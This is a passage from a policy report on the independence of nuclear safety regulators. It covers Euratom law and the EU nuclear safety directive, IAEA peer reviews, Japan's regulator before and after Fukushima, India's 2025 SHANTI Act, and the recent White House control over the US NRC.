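In *Commission v Council* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Communities mostly agreed with the Commission. It called the distinction between protecting public health and making radiation sources safe "artificial", because nobody can protect people from radiation without controlling its sources. Euratom could not authorise a plant itself, but it could pass a law requiring its members to run an authorisation system. The Court therefore annulled the declaration insofar as it left out several articles of the Convention, including Article 7 on national licensing and inspection.

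Article 8 was not one of them. The Commission had not claimed it in its original proposal or raised it in court, so the judgment did not establish that Euratom could legislate on regulators' independence. But if Euratom may require a licensing system to protect health, it can presumably also require that the licensing body be free to refuse a dangerous plant. The Council took this further step in 2009, when it passed a directive on nuclear safety that cited the judgment. *Nuclear Safety and Security in Europe* credits the Court's case law with giving Euratom a role in safety for which the treaty has no separate legal basis.

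### What the directive adds to Article 8

The 2009 text of Article 5, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2008)790*, stayed close to the Convention. It required member states to ensure that the regulator was "functionally separate" from any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. But its wording was firmer than the Convention's, using "shall ensure" without the qualifier "appropriate steps".

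After the Fukushima accident, EU leaders asked the Commission to review the law, and in 2014 the Council strengthened Article 5 of *Council Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (Council of the European Union, 2009). The amended directive makes "effective independence from undue influence" a separate duty and lists what national law must require of the regulator.

| | Convention, Article 8 | EU directive, Article 5 since 2014 |
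|---|---|---|
| Separation | "Appropriate steps" towards effective separation from promoters and users | Functional separation, which the state must ensure |
| Instructions | Not mentioned | The regulator neither seeks nor takes them from promoters or users |
| Grounds for decisions | Not mentioned | Robust and transparent safety requirements |
| Budget | Adequate financial resources | A dedicated and appropriate budget, which the regulator manages |
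| Staff | Adequate competence and human resources | An appropriate number of qualified staff |
| Conflicts of interest | Not mentioned | Procedures to prevent and resolve them |
| Public information | Not mentioned | The regulator needs no other body's clearance to release safety information, subject to interests such as security |
| Appointment and dismissal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The ban on instructions fills the most important gap in Article 8, which leaves it arguable whether a regulator may work under an energy minister who promotes nuclear power. Under the directive, national law must at least forbid the regulator to take that minister's instructions on its regulatory work. The ban does not clearly cover a prime minister, or an environment minister with no stake in nuclear energy, but the general duty of independence should, because it applies to undue influence from any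 source. The preamble to the amending law, *Council Directive 2014/87/Euratom* (2014), mentions influence from "changing political, economic or societal conditions", but also preserves governments' right to issue "general policy guidelines". Governments may therefore probably set general policy but not direct decisions on individual licences, which is where the IAEA's advisers drew the line.

The rules on conflicts of interest and public information also have no counterpart in Article 8. The Council's reason for the conflict-of-interest rules was the shortage of nuclear experts, which means the same people may move between the industry and the regulator. The public information rules prevent a ministry from holding back a safety warning by refusing to approve it.

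The budget rule is a smaller improvement. The directive lists the regulator's main tasks, including inspection and a part in setting safety requirements, which makes it harder for a government to reduce the funding it owes the regulator by assigning it fewer tasks. But the directive doesn't specify who approves the budget, and it lets member states give the regulator power only to "propose" enforcement that another body carries out. In a few member states, the government itself grants licences after the regulator has assessed the plant's safety, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Directive 2009/71/Euratom* (2022).

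EU law also covers research reactors and fuel factories, so a research ministry can no longer both run a reactor and regulate it. *Council Directive 2011/70/Euratom* (2011) requires waste regulators to be functionally separate from any body that manages waste, whereas the Joint Convention accepts a single organisation that both manages waste and regulates it.

### Reviews a government cannot decline

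At least once every ten years, each member state must assess its regulatory system and invite an international peer review of it. Through their EU group, ENSREG, the national regulators agreed with the IAEA to use IRRS missions for these reviews, and the Commission helps pay for the missions.

This largely solves the problem that governments with something to hide could avoid a review by not inviting one. Every member state had hosted a mission by March 2022, and all met the July 2021 deadline except Portugal, whose mission was delayed by the pandemic. Lithuania hosted a mission in May 2026, ten years after its first, and the Lithuanian news site Lrytas reported that the findings would go to the European Commission as well as the government.

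The duty has much less effect on what happens during a mission. In the directive's preamble, the Council called these reviews "neither an inspection nor an audit" and left each state free to choose which parts of its system the reviewers examine. A government could try to leave out its own dealings with the regulator, although the directive requires a review of the "relevant" parts. The government must report the outcome to the Commission and the other member states, but the article on reviews does not oblige it to act on the findings.

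Even so, most countries seem to have acted on them. The 28 missions to EU countries between 2015 and 2019 produced 405 recommendations, of which 81 concerned the government's own responsibilities. The follow-up missions in those years closed about 86 percent of the recommendations and suggestions they checked. But as the British case showed, reviewers may close a finding before the work is complete. The European Commission also did not publish separate figures for findings on independence, which ministers like least, so the rate for those could be lower.

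The directive also requires a second, stricter kind of review. At least every six years, all member states with relevant installations assess the same safety topic, and regulators from other countries examine their reports. States must publish the main results and take appropriate follow-up measures. The first round, in 2017 and 2018, covered the ageing of reactors. Sixteen member states took part, along with Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The public could submit questions about the national reports, which is not possible at the Convention's review meetings. The reviewers found no major deficiencies in how countries managed ageing at power plants, but they identified improvements, and the countries published plans for making them.

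ENSREG chose fire protection for the second round of reviews. It could hardly have chosen regulators' independence, because the directive limits these reviews to the safety of installations. The stricter procedure therefore applies to technical matters such as fire protection, while the regulator's independence falls under the ten-yearly review, over which the government has more control.

### What the Commission has enforced

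A directive sets a result that each country must achieve through its own laws. According to Euratom's report to the Convention's other parties, the Commission assesses draft laws that governments send it and holds workshops and bilateral meetings about them. If a government still falls short, the Commission can send a letter of formal notice and then a reasoned opinion, before taking the case to the Court. A country that ignores the Court's judgment can face a fine.

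Belgium went through the early steps of infringement proceedings over the 2014 amendments. Member states had until 15 August 2017 to write the amendments into national law, and Belgium had not notified the Commission of any measures by then. The Commission sent it a letter of formal notice in December 2017. Belgium submitted some measures in February 2018, but they did not satisfy the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *Three countries called on to transpose nuclear safety directive* (2018). The European Commission's *June infringements package* (2018) announced a reasoned opinion against Belgium, less than ten months after the deadline, and also called on Poland and Spain to finish transposing the amendments.

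The Convention has nothing comparable. However, the Commission accused Belgium of failing to notify legislation, not of interfering with its regulator. The Commission can prove a failure to notify by checking its own files, but to prove that a minister had pressured a regulator, it would need witnesses or documents from inside the government. The Court does not appear to have ruled on such a case under Article 5.

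The Commission does sometimes check the content of national laws. On the same day, it announced letters of formal notice to six other countries for incorrectly transposing parts of the waste directive into national law. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2020 that the Commission had generally met its responsibilities on nuclear safety, but recommended that it update how it assesses whether countries have transposed Euratom's directives.

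The Commission's 2022 review of the nuclear safety directive suggests that there were more gaps in national law to pursue. Only a few countries expressly forbade the regulator to take instructions, and most had no explicit rule allowing it to publish information without clearance. Governments said that both protections followed from the regulator's general position. This answer is weak because the directive requires national law to impose these duties, and a regulator resisting a minister would rather cite a statute than rely on an inference. The Commission's staff recorded the omissions without calling them breaches.

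The same review shows the limits of self-reporting. Governments reported no difficulty funding their regulators adequately, but several IRRS missions and regulators' own annual reports indicated that financing needed more work. Some countries also allowed regulatory staff to sit on a nuclear company's board as the state's representative, which the Commission's staff thought could cast doubt on the regulator's independence.

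Malta's law is an extreme example of declaring a regulator independent and then contradicting that declaration. Under the *Convention on Nuclear Safety Regulations* (2007), as amended in 2017, the radiation protection board acts "independently and autonomously", free from anyone's direction or control, but the next clause puts it under the "general direction and control of the Prime Minister". The board's duties even include advising the prime minister that it needs to make decisions without undue interference. The contradiction could do little harm in Malta, which has no nuclear plants, and the prime minister's written directions must be general. In a country with reactors, the same clauses would give the regulator and the minister equally good grounds for claiming final authority.

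Still, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and other countries reorganised their regulators between 2017 and 2022, partly to make them stronger and more independent or to carry out IRRS recommendations. The directive probably helped, though some of these governments might have acted anyway. In *Commission publishes its second report* (2022), the European Commission judged overall implementation good but listed regulators' independence among the areas that still needed work.

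### Why Europe could make the duties binding

European governments had accepted the Court of Justice decades earlier, mainly for the sake of a common market, so they did not have to create a court for nuclear regulators. The Court later extended its reach to reactor safety through its interpretation of the Euratom treaty. That treaty also lets the Council adopt basic standards by a qualified majority, so no single government could veto the directive, whereas one government could block a finding at the Convention's review meetings. A worldwide agreement on AI would start without majority voting or a court whose authority governments had already accepted.

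The directive was also easier for governments to accept because their own regulators had helped shape it. Regulators from countries with nuclear plants had already been agreeing on common safety levels for reactors, and in October 2008 ENSREG adopted ten principles for drafting the directive. The regulators' involvement may also help explain why peer reviewers are so respectful of national differences.

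Enlargement gave the EU a different kind of leverage. Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria agreed to close older Soviet-designed reactors as part of their terms for joining. This accession pressure made the safety of one country's reactors a normal subject for the others to negotiate, though it did not directly produce the directive, which the Council passed after all three had joined. Countries that want to join now have to adopt the directive. The pressure is strongest before they join, because afterwards the Commission has to rely on infringement cases.

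Those cases depend on information, and the Commission now has less of it. The Council cut the directive's reporting duties to reduce the administrative burden, so countries had to report on implementation only in 2014 and 2020. The Commission's 2022 report was the last one required. Some countries had also failed to send the Commission their IRRS reports, which the directive requires them to do, although the reports were public on the IAEA's website.

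The Commission also enforces these rules on behalf of Euratom, whose treaty gives it the task of helping nuclear industries grow. As with the IAEA, this conflict is less serious than the AEC's double mandate, and the Court can overrule Euratom's institutions. But a Commission that wanted more reactors built might be slow to sue a government for rushing its regulator.

The largest gap, shown in the last row of the table, is that the directive sets no term of office and no grounds for removal, so a government that may not instruct its regulator can still replace the person in charge. The Commission's staff found that only a few countries, such as Spain and the Netherlands, had clearly defined procedures for appointing and dismissing a regulator's senior officials. To challenge a dismissal elsewhere, the Commission would have to argue that the dismissal was itself undue influence, and it would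 need evidence of the reason for it.

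## Two tests of the missions: Japan and India

Japan and India both accepted the Convention's separation duty, which no court enforces. Both invited IRRS missions while their regulators still answered to officials who promoted nuclear power. Japan's regulator stayed inside the energy ministry until after the Fukushima accident of 2011. India's Parliament gave its regulator a statutory basis in December 2025, almost 45 years after a committee first recommended it.

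### Japan's regulator inside the energy ministry

Japan created the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) in 2001. It was attached to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy (ANRE), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Both METI and ANRE set energy policy and promoted nuclear power. NISA assessed the utilities' applications and inspected their plants, but the METI minister signed the licences. If safety and promotion conflicted, the law required the minister to put safety first.

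Two commissions outside METI also advised on licences. The Nuclear Safety Commission rechecked NISA's assessments and could send the minister recommendations, which he had to consider but did not have to follow. Japan's Atomic Energy Commission considered, among other things, whether each licence would hinder the planned development of nuclear energy.

The METI minister's power to license made him part of the regulatory body as the Convention defines it, so a promoter of nuclear power was regulating reactors. His duty to put safety first gave some protection, but he also decided whether he had met it.

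### What the reviewers found in 2007

Ten regulators from nine countries, led by André-Claude Lacoste of France, visited Tokyo with IAEA staff from 25 to 30 June 2007. They concluded in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) that NISA was "effectively independent from ANRE", as the IAEA then required. They added only a suggestion that Japanese law could reflect this more clearly in future.

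The finding covers ANRE but not METI. In the same passage, the reviewers recorded that METI promoted nuclear energy and that NISA's authority came from METI's minister. They did not explain how NISA could be independent of METI when that minister signed NISA's licences. They noted that the bodies involved in licensing had always reached consensus, which could mean that nobody had interfered with NISA or that NISA had never proposed anything the others would resist.

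The reviewers also described two groups of NISA staff. One joined METI after university and moved between its departments, normally spending at least three years at NISA. The other came in mid-career, mostly from private companies, including reactor manufacturers and utilities. An official who expected to return to METI's energy work had an obvious reason not to make enemies there. The reviewers raised the rotation as a threat to NISA's expertise but not to its independence, and suggested that NISA consider moving people, especially senior managers, less often or in different patterns.

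According to another passage, Japan had no legal rules for accidents more severe than the ones its plants were designed to withstand, because officials considered the plants safe enough already. NISA had "strongly requested" that utilities prepare for such accidents, but preparation was voluntary. In 2011, a tsunami caused this kind of accident at Fukushima Daiichi.

The reviewers saw little sign that the industry controlled NISA. If anything, they thought it overruled the utilities too readily and made too many detailed decisions itself, and they praised its programme for managing relations with companies and the public. They may have been right about what they saw, since a regulator can be strict about welds and paperwork but still let the companies decide the most expensive question, which is how to survive an accident beyond the plant's design.

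### The follow-up that Japan postponed

At the Convention's next review meeting, the other parties challenged Japan to draw up an action plan on the IRRS findings and prepare for a follow-up mission. The two kinds of peer review are meant to support each other in this way.

The Government of Japan replied in September 2010 in its *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting*. It argued that there was "effective separation" because the minister had entrusted regulation to NISA, which either made decisions itself or took its proposals to him "without involvement of ANRE". It also cited the Nuclear Safety Commission's power to supervise and audit NISA's work. Like the reviewers, the government showed that ANRE stayed out of licensing but did not address the minister's responsibility for both ANRE and NISA. NISA had written the report in cooperation with ANRE and the utilities' federation,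 so promoters of nuclear power helped prepare the case that the regulator was separate from them.

The government had planned to invite the follow-up mission for February 2010 but postponed it, explaining that a review would be more useful once NISA had carried out the proposals of an advisory subcommittee that had studied the 2007 findings. The explanation is reasonable, and nobody outside Japan had the power to reject it. No follow-up took place before the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011.

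Japan was generally willing to let foreign experts in, but it was much quicker to invite engineers to look at a damaged plant than to invite regulators back to look at NISA. On 16 July 2007, about two weeks after the IRRS team left, an earthquake struck the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, which the team had visited. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which also owned Fukushima Daiichi. At one reactor the ground shook more than twice as hard as the designers had assumed. Japan hosted an IAEA mission on earthquake safety three weeks after the earthquake and two follow-ups by the end of 2008.

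During the Convention's review, the other parties had identified another weakness and asked Japan to consider "back-fitting", which means making old plants meet new standards. Japan answered that it had not made back-fitting part of its system because its plants had enough safety margin built in. This was a poor answer, but the review gave the other parties no way to act on it.

### What the Diet's commission found

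In December 2011 the Diet, Japan's parliament, appointed an independent commission, known as NAIIC, to investigate the direct and indirect causes of the Fukushima accident. *The official report of the Fukushima nuclear accident independent investigation commission* (NAIIC, 2012) describes the commission as the first of its kind in the history of Japan's constitutional government. NAIIC had about six months, and its members held 900 hours of hearings and made nine trips to nuclear plants.

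In its summary, reprinted in beSpacific's *Report*, the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It traced the root causes to the way organisations and regulation worked rather than to any individual's incompetence. It also found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*.

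Hindsight explains some of the difference between this verdict and the one in 2007, because investigators who know that a plant melted down will judge every concession to its owner more harshly. But the commission also had advantages that no IRRS team has. The 2007 reviewers had six days and started from NISA's own assessment of itself, in a process the IAEA called a "mutual learning mechanism" rather than an inspection or an audit. Reviewers working this way can establish which department signs what, but they are much less likely to discover that a regulator has stopped asking a company for expensive improvements.

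Separation alone would not have solved every problem the commission found. NISA was also close to TEPCO, and moving the agency from METI to another ministry would not have changed that. The two problems probably reinforced each other, though, because a regulator that wanted to confront the largest utility would have needed the support of a minister who was counting on that utility's reactors.

### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

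In June 2012 Japan decided to abolish NISA. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), opened on 19 September under the environment ministry, so the regulator's chain of command no longer included the energy ministry. The government could have made this change at any time since joining the Convention.

An IRRS team visited the new regulator from 10 to 22 January 2016. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) was broader than the 2007 review, covering research reactors, radioactive waste and radiation sources as well as power plants. The team said that the NRA had demonstrated independence and transparency since 2012 but needed more technical competence before more plants restarted (IAEA, 2016). The reform had changed whom the regulator answered to faster than it could supply experienced staff. American officials had warned in 1956 that a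 purely regulatory agency would have this difficulty.

The team also told Japan to strengthen its inspections. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the reviewers, said the 2007 mission had raised the same issue and Japan had never acted on it, according to the news report *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). Japan had introduced a new inspection system in 2009, so he presumably meant that this system did not address the criticism.

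This time there was a follow-up mission, from 14 to 21 January 2020 (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to Japan*, 2020). The team concluded that Japan had strengthened its inspections, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. It still recommended improvements in transport safety and in protecting workers from radiation.

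The inspection issue is about as close to an experiment as these reviews offer, because reviewers raised it twice in Japan and got a clear result only the second time. The IAEA had no more power over Japan in 2016 than in 2007, but by 2016 it was advising a country that already wanted to change. Japan had a new regulator, whose chairman publicly accepted the criticism, and a public that had watched the old regulator fail.

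### India's regulator and the department above it

The Indian government set up the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in 1983. The government relied on a clause of the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 that allowed it to delegate powers to a subordinate authority, so no law created the Board or protected it. The Department of Atomic Energy, which answers to the prime minister, was responsible for generating nuclear power. The Board was supposed to regulate the department, but the Board's chairman reported to the chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, who was also the department's most senior official.

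India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined this arrangement in CAG's *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012). It cited Article 8, which India had accepted when it ratified the Convention in March 2005, and tested the Board against four criteria that it attributed to the IAEA:

- a regulator whose work is institutionally separate from other nuclear functions
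- fixed terms for its officials, with limits on removing them for political reasons
- its own authority over budget and hiring
- a superior with no conflicting responsibilities

The Board failed all four. Its chairman was appointed for three years "or until further orders", and the department handled its budget. The department had also written every set of safety rules in force. The maximum fine for breaking them was 500 rupees, which is trivial for a company that runs reactors. The auditor concluded that the Board had no effective independence under the IAEA's criteria. The test was stricter than Article 8 of the Convention, but the Board's reporting line would have been hard to defend even under that article.

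The Board disagreed, telling a parliamentary committee that it was "fully autonomous" in its regulatory decisions and had not let its legal status interfere with them, according to Deccan Herald. The auditor's chapter on the Board's legal position mentions no case in which the department overruled it on safety, so the Board may have been right about its past decisions. But it was asking the public to trust officials whose superiors could replace them at any time.

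The auditor also traced how long the government had known about the problem. A committee recommended a statutory regulator in 1981, before the Board existed, and another called for stronger legislation in 1997. Ministers approved an amendment in 2002, but officials had to restart consultations after a change of government. A finished draft went to the Cabinet Secretariat in August 2007 but was withdrawn the next month. The department returned to the subject in 2010, after discarded radiation equipment from Delhi University killed a person in the Mayapuri district.

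A bill to replace the Board with a new statutory authority reached Parliament on 7 September 2011, six months after the Fukushima accident, but never passed. In August 2012 the auditor published a report that quoted the Diet commission's findings as a warning and noted that the IAEA had never reviewed the Board. An IRRS team came in 2015 and recommended that India put the regulator's independence into law. Parliament did not act on the Board's legal status until ten years later.

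### What the Act of 2025 separates

In December 2025 Parliament passed a law that replaces the 1962 Act and gives the Board a statutory basis. The law, published in The Gazette of India as *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act* (2025), is usually called the SHANTI Act. Near the beginning, it defines "Central Government" as the Department of Atomic Energy, which affects almost everything else in the Act.

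| | The auditor's findings in 2012 | The Act of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Powers delegated by the government | A Board recognised by statute |
| Choice of members | Not examined | The department appoints them, on the advice of a committee that India's Atomic Energy Commission sets up |
| Term of office | Three years "or until further orders" | Three years, renewable, with listed grounds for removal |
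| Money and staff | The department handles the budget | The department supplies the staff the Board says it needs, and sets the chairperson's financial powers |
| Safety rules | All written by the department | The Board writes safety regulations, while the department keeps its own power to make rules |

Some of these changes are substantial. The Act lists five grounds for removing a member, including conflict of interest and abuse of office, and gives the member a right to be heard on those two. The Convention and the EU directive have no such list. Members may not work for a licence holder for two years after they leave. A plant that could expose people to radiation needs a licence from the department and a safety authorisation from the Board, which the Board may refuse. An Indian minister who wants a reactor will therefore need the Board's approval, whereas in Japan before 2012 the minister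 who promoted nuclear power gave every approval.

The department nevertheless keeps a large role in regulation. It grants the licences, whose conditions can cover safety matters such as a plant's design, operation and radioactive waste. It may license its own plants and those of state companies. Under the Convention's definition, the department would therefore be part of the regulatory body, although it also promotes nuclear energy. India's best reply is that the department cannot override the Board's refusal of an authorisation. That is a fair point, but it is weakened because the department also decides whether the Board's members get another term.

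Several smaller clauses also favour the department:

- It may exempt defence and security activities from the Board's authority.
- It may create a different regulator for the design and development of advanced reactors. If such a reactor were a civil power plant, Article 8 would cover the new regulator too, but nothing in the clause requires it to be separate from the department.
- When the Board recommends announcing a nuclear incident, the department may decline if it considers the risk insignificant.
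- Board members may never disclose matters that came before them in office, which would make it risky for a former member to describe political pressure.
- The Board needs government approval to deal with international organisations, so it could not invite an IRRS mission by itself.

The department also decides when the Act takes effect and may choose different dates for different parts. It could therefore open the market to private companies before the Board's new protections apply. The government began consulting on the detailed rules in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*. The Act's provisions were still not in force then, according to the law firm Fox Mandal.

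### Disaster, politics, suppliers or review?

In Japan the accident clearly mattered most. When the reactors melted down, Article 8 had been in force for more than fourteen years, and NISA had been inside METI for ten of them. Japan replaced NISA eighteen months later. The Diet commission deserves little credit for the decision to abolish NISA, which came in June 2012, a month before the commission published its summary. The peer reviews deserve even less. If the 2007 team had recommended moving NISA out of METI, Japan might well have ignored it, as it apparently ignored the advice on inspections, but critics could have quoted the recommendation. Instead, the team's actual finding gave the government a good answer to them.

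The international standards may have influenced the form of the reform more than its timing. By 2012 "effective separation" was a familiar idea written into a treaty, and the Japanese government, which urgently needed to rebuild trust, could adopt it without much argument. This influence is hard to prove, because any government would have wanted to distance itself from NISA after the accident.

India's reform is harder to attribute to a single cause. The timing of the 2011 bill suggests that Fukushima helped produce it, but without a disaster at home the pressure was not strong enough to get it passed. There is little sign that joining the Convention made a difference. In July 2005, less than four months after India ratified it, the department ordered another review of its draft amendments, but the auditor's chronology lists the reasons as a new law on weapons of mass destruction and a joint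 statement with the United States.

The 2025 Act came when the government wanted far more reactors. In announcing it, the government set a goal of 100 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047 and presented the Board's new status alongside private participation (PIB, *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Bill*, 2025). The Act's preamble lists artificial intelligence among the industries that will need the electricity.

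Foreign suppliers had their own reasons to want a new law, since the old one let a plant's operator sue them over defective equipment even if the contract said nothing about it. Indian Infrastructure's *A New Approach* reports that this risk had kept foreign technology out. The Act limits such claims to cases where the contract provides for them or someone intended the damage. Suppliers' objections explain that limit well, but not the Board's new status, which does not reduce a supplier's liability.

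Private investors are a better explanation for the Board. A company that builds a reactor in India will compete with state companies, and it will not want their parent department to control the safety regulator. Nuclear projects also take decades to pay off, and investors are unlikely to commit money without some regulatory certainty, as ThePrint points out. This may be why the government did in 2025 what committees, the auditor and the IAEA had recommended for decades. It also fits what the Act leaves out, because investors need a predictable regulator with clear legal powers but may not much mind if the department chooses its members, as long as the regulator treats investors fairly.

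The 2015 mission probably helped a little by giving officials who favoured reform an outside opinion to cite. But it recommended what Indian committees had already proposed, and the government did not follow its advice until it had another reason to.

### Does independence make plants safer?

The best evidence from Japan is how the failure happened. NISA could only request preparations for severe accidents, the law did not make old plants meet new standards, and the agency was too close to the company that would have paid for both. A more independent regulator could have demanded more, and with stronger legal powers it could have enforced those demands. Its ability to anticipate the tsunami in time would have depended on its expertise. Three Mile Island had already shown that independence alone is not enough.

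India is a difficult case for the view that independence is indispensable. In the 2025 Act, Parliament describes the country's safety record as "excellent", and India built that record under a Board whose independence CAG judged to be on "very tenuous ground". Parliament was hardly neutral, and severe accidents are so rare that a country can avoid one for decades even with a weak regulator. Still, the Board's defenders can fairly ask what harm its limited independence had done.

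The natural way to answer them would be to compare regulators' independence with plant safety across many countries. The Indian auditor compared a few countries, but only to show that Australia, Canada, France, Pakistan and the United States had created their regulators by law. It did not look at safety results, and Australia has no nuclear power plants. The argument in both Japan and India therefore rests on single cases and on reasoning about incentives.

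Such a study would also be difficult to do well. Severe accidents have been too rare for a statistical comparison, and minor incidents are a poor substitute, because a country with a stricter regulator may report more of them. Minor incidents can also reveal little about the risk of a severe accident. In its 2010 report to the Convention, Japan's government counted 63 events at its plants over three years, none above level 1 on the seven-level international scale, and concluded that nothing had significantly affected safety. The Fukushima accident, which Japan rated at level 7, began six months after the date of that report.

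## The United States: presidential control and the separation duty

Japan and India were slow to separate their regulators from officials who promoted nuclear power. The United States made this separation in 1974, and other countries came to treat its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a model. Since February 2025, President Donald Trump has brought the NRC under much closer control while pressing for more nuclear power. Whether this breaches Article 8 is debatable, because the NRC remains separate from the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power.

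### From the first order to the Supreme Court

On 18 February 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14215, which covers all independent regulatory agencies. The White House reviews most agencies' rules before they take effect, but it had long exempted the NRC. The order ended that exemption and required the heads of independent agencies to coordinate their policies and priorities with the president's office.

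In American law, the NRC's general rules largely determine who gets a reactor licence. Adam Stein points out in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, that only the NRC's commissioners can license a reactor, and that they may not refuse one that meets the stated requirements. If the White House gets a requirement relaxed when it reviews the rules, it can therefore affect every later application without intervening in individual cases.

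Executive Order 14300, issued on 23 May 2025, directed the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, according to Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, though it also required the reforms to preserve the country's "leading reputation for nuclear safety". *How Trump's Nuclear EO Has Transformed The NRC* (Clark 2026) calls the order the most sweeping reform of the agency in a generation. Congress created the NRC so that people with no promotional duty would judge safety. A president can reasonably want faster licensing, but an instruction to encourage new plants gives the regulators back part of that duty.

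In June the White House dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. According to ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*, no president had fired an NRC commissioner before, and Hanson had spoken out about the importance of the agency's independence. The 1974 Act allowed his removal only for a cause such as neglect of duty. *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private discussion that Columbia University hosted for former NRC commissioners and senior staff in February 2026. One participant said Trump had fired Hanson without cause. The participants also discussed a chilling effect on the remaining commissioners, who might now push back less against the White House, and on staff, who could no longer be sure their managers would support them.

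A year after Hanson's dismissal, the Supreme Court removed most of the legal basis for objecting to it. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had fired in March 2025. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress may not require the president to have cause for dismissing the heads of agencies that exercise executive power (Sidley, *The End of the Independent Agency*, 2026). It overruled a 1935 precedent that had supported such requirements.

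On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection against dismissal, because it considered the central bank unique in American history (Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*). The NRC probably cannot claim the same exception. It licenses companies and punishes them for violations, which is ordinary executive work, and it has nothing like the long tradition of central banking on which the Court relied. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor complained that the majority had left its exceptions "undefined", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*. A dismissed NRC commissioner could therefore still argue for an exception, but would probably lose.

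### Fewer staff and new rules

In May 2026 Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired only 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The White House had proposed cutting another 196 posts, which it put at 7 percent of the workforce. That implies a workforce of about 2,800, so the 510 departures equal nearly a fifth of it. ProPublica found that the losses were heaviest among experienced staff and in the teams responsible for the safety of reactors and nuclear materials. These losses matter under Article 8 regardless of the president's powers, because the article also requires a regulator to have adequate competence and staff.

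The NRC has also considered an internal proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent without reducing the number of inspectors based at each plant, according to *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026). An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety issues that the plants' own staff had missed.

Some of the pressure for reform has a sound basis. According to Stein, the commissioners have taken an average of 270 days since 2019 to vote on policies and rules from their staff, although their own procedures allow 18 to 60 days. They completed only a fifth of these votes on time. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that rising demand for electricity requires faster licensing. *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* (Acharya, 2026) reports that he nonetheless defended the agency's autonomy. The IAEA's advisers would accept part of the case for reform,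 since they want governments to hold regulators to account for poor performance.

The NRC proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules in September 2026, and on 22 October it announced the first major change to its reactor rules under Executive Order 14300, according to releases that Newsroom America republished. Applicants for a commercial licence may now rely on analyses and test data from demonstration programmes at the Department of Energy and the defence department.

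Repeating a sound fuel test would waste money, but the NRC needs enough experts to tell whether a test was sound. At the May hearing, Nieh promised no "rubber-stamping" but did not directly answer a question about how the agency would check the other departments' data.

In 2025 an official from the Department of Government Efficiency, a team set up to cut federal spending, reportedly said he expected the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rubber-stamp designs that the Department of Energy had already approved. That summer another member of the team, Seth Cohen, led a meeting of Department of Energy officials in Idaho. According to records that ProPublica reviewed, he told them, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." The Energy Department later made him its chief counsel for nuclear policy.

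These remarks are good evidence of what some officials on the promotional side expected, but not of what the NRC did. The former officials at Columbia, who were mostly alarmed, cited no reactor that the NRC had licensed over its own staff's safety objections. One of them thought the changes did not necessarily pose an immediate safety concern but could cause problems later, after the people responsible had left government.

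### What Washington told other governments

The NRC finished the US national report for the Convention's April 2026 review meeting in August 2025, two months after Hanson's dismissal. In the chapter on Article 8, it wrote that a president could remove commissioners only for the reasons listed in the 1974 Act, and that Congress had achieved a "complete separation" of regulatory from promotional responsibilities. This was a fair description of the statute at the time, but the chapter does not mention Hanson's dismissal or Executive Order 14300.

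The NRC did disclose the February order. It explained that it had lost its exemption from White House review, could not finalise a significant rule until that review was complete, and was still evaluating the order. It added that the order was to be carried out in line with existing law and did not reduce the powers Congress had given to agencies. The Convention's reporting duty therefore led to some disclosure, but only about an order the White House had already published.

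The chapter also describes some protections that still matter. In licensing hearings, strict rules prevent outsiders from privately giving the NRC's judges and commissioners information about a case. Opponents can challenge a licence in court, where the NRC may have its own lawyers. These protections make it harder for the White House to intervene quietly in an individual licence, but they do much less to prevent it from influencing the rules that the licence must meet.

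Other passages seem out of place in a chapter about separation. The NRC describes its mission as protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology. It also says a new planning system will align its programmes with "national priorities, such as clean nuclear energy deployment and public safety". A sceptical government could fairly ask what happens when deployment and safety conflict, though the NRC may have meant only that a regulator can help deployment by approving safe designs promptly.

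Both executive orders and Hanson's dismissal were public well before the deadline for other parties to submit written questions, but any questions and answers about them are confidential. The national report's statement about removing commissioners was out of date by the end of June 2026.

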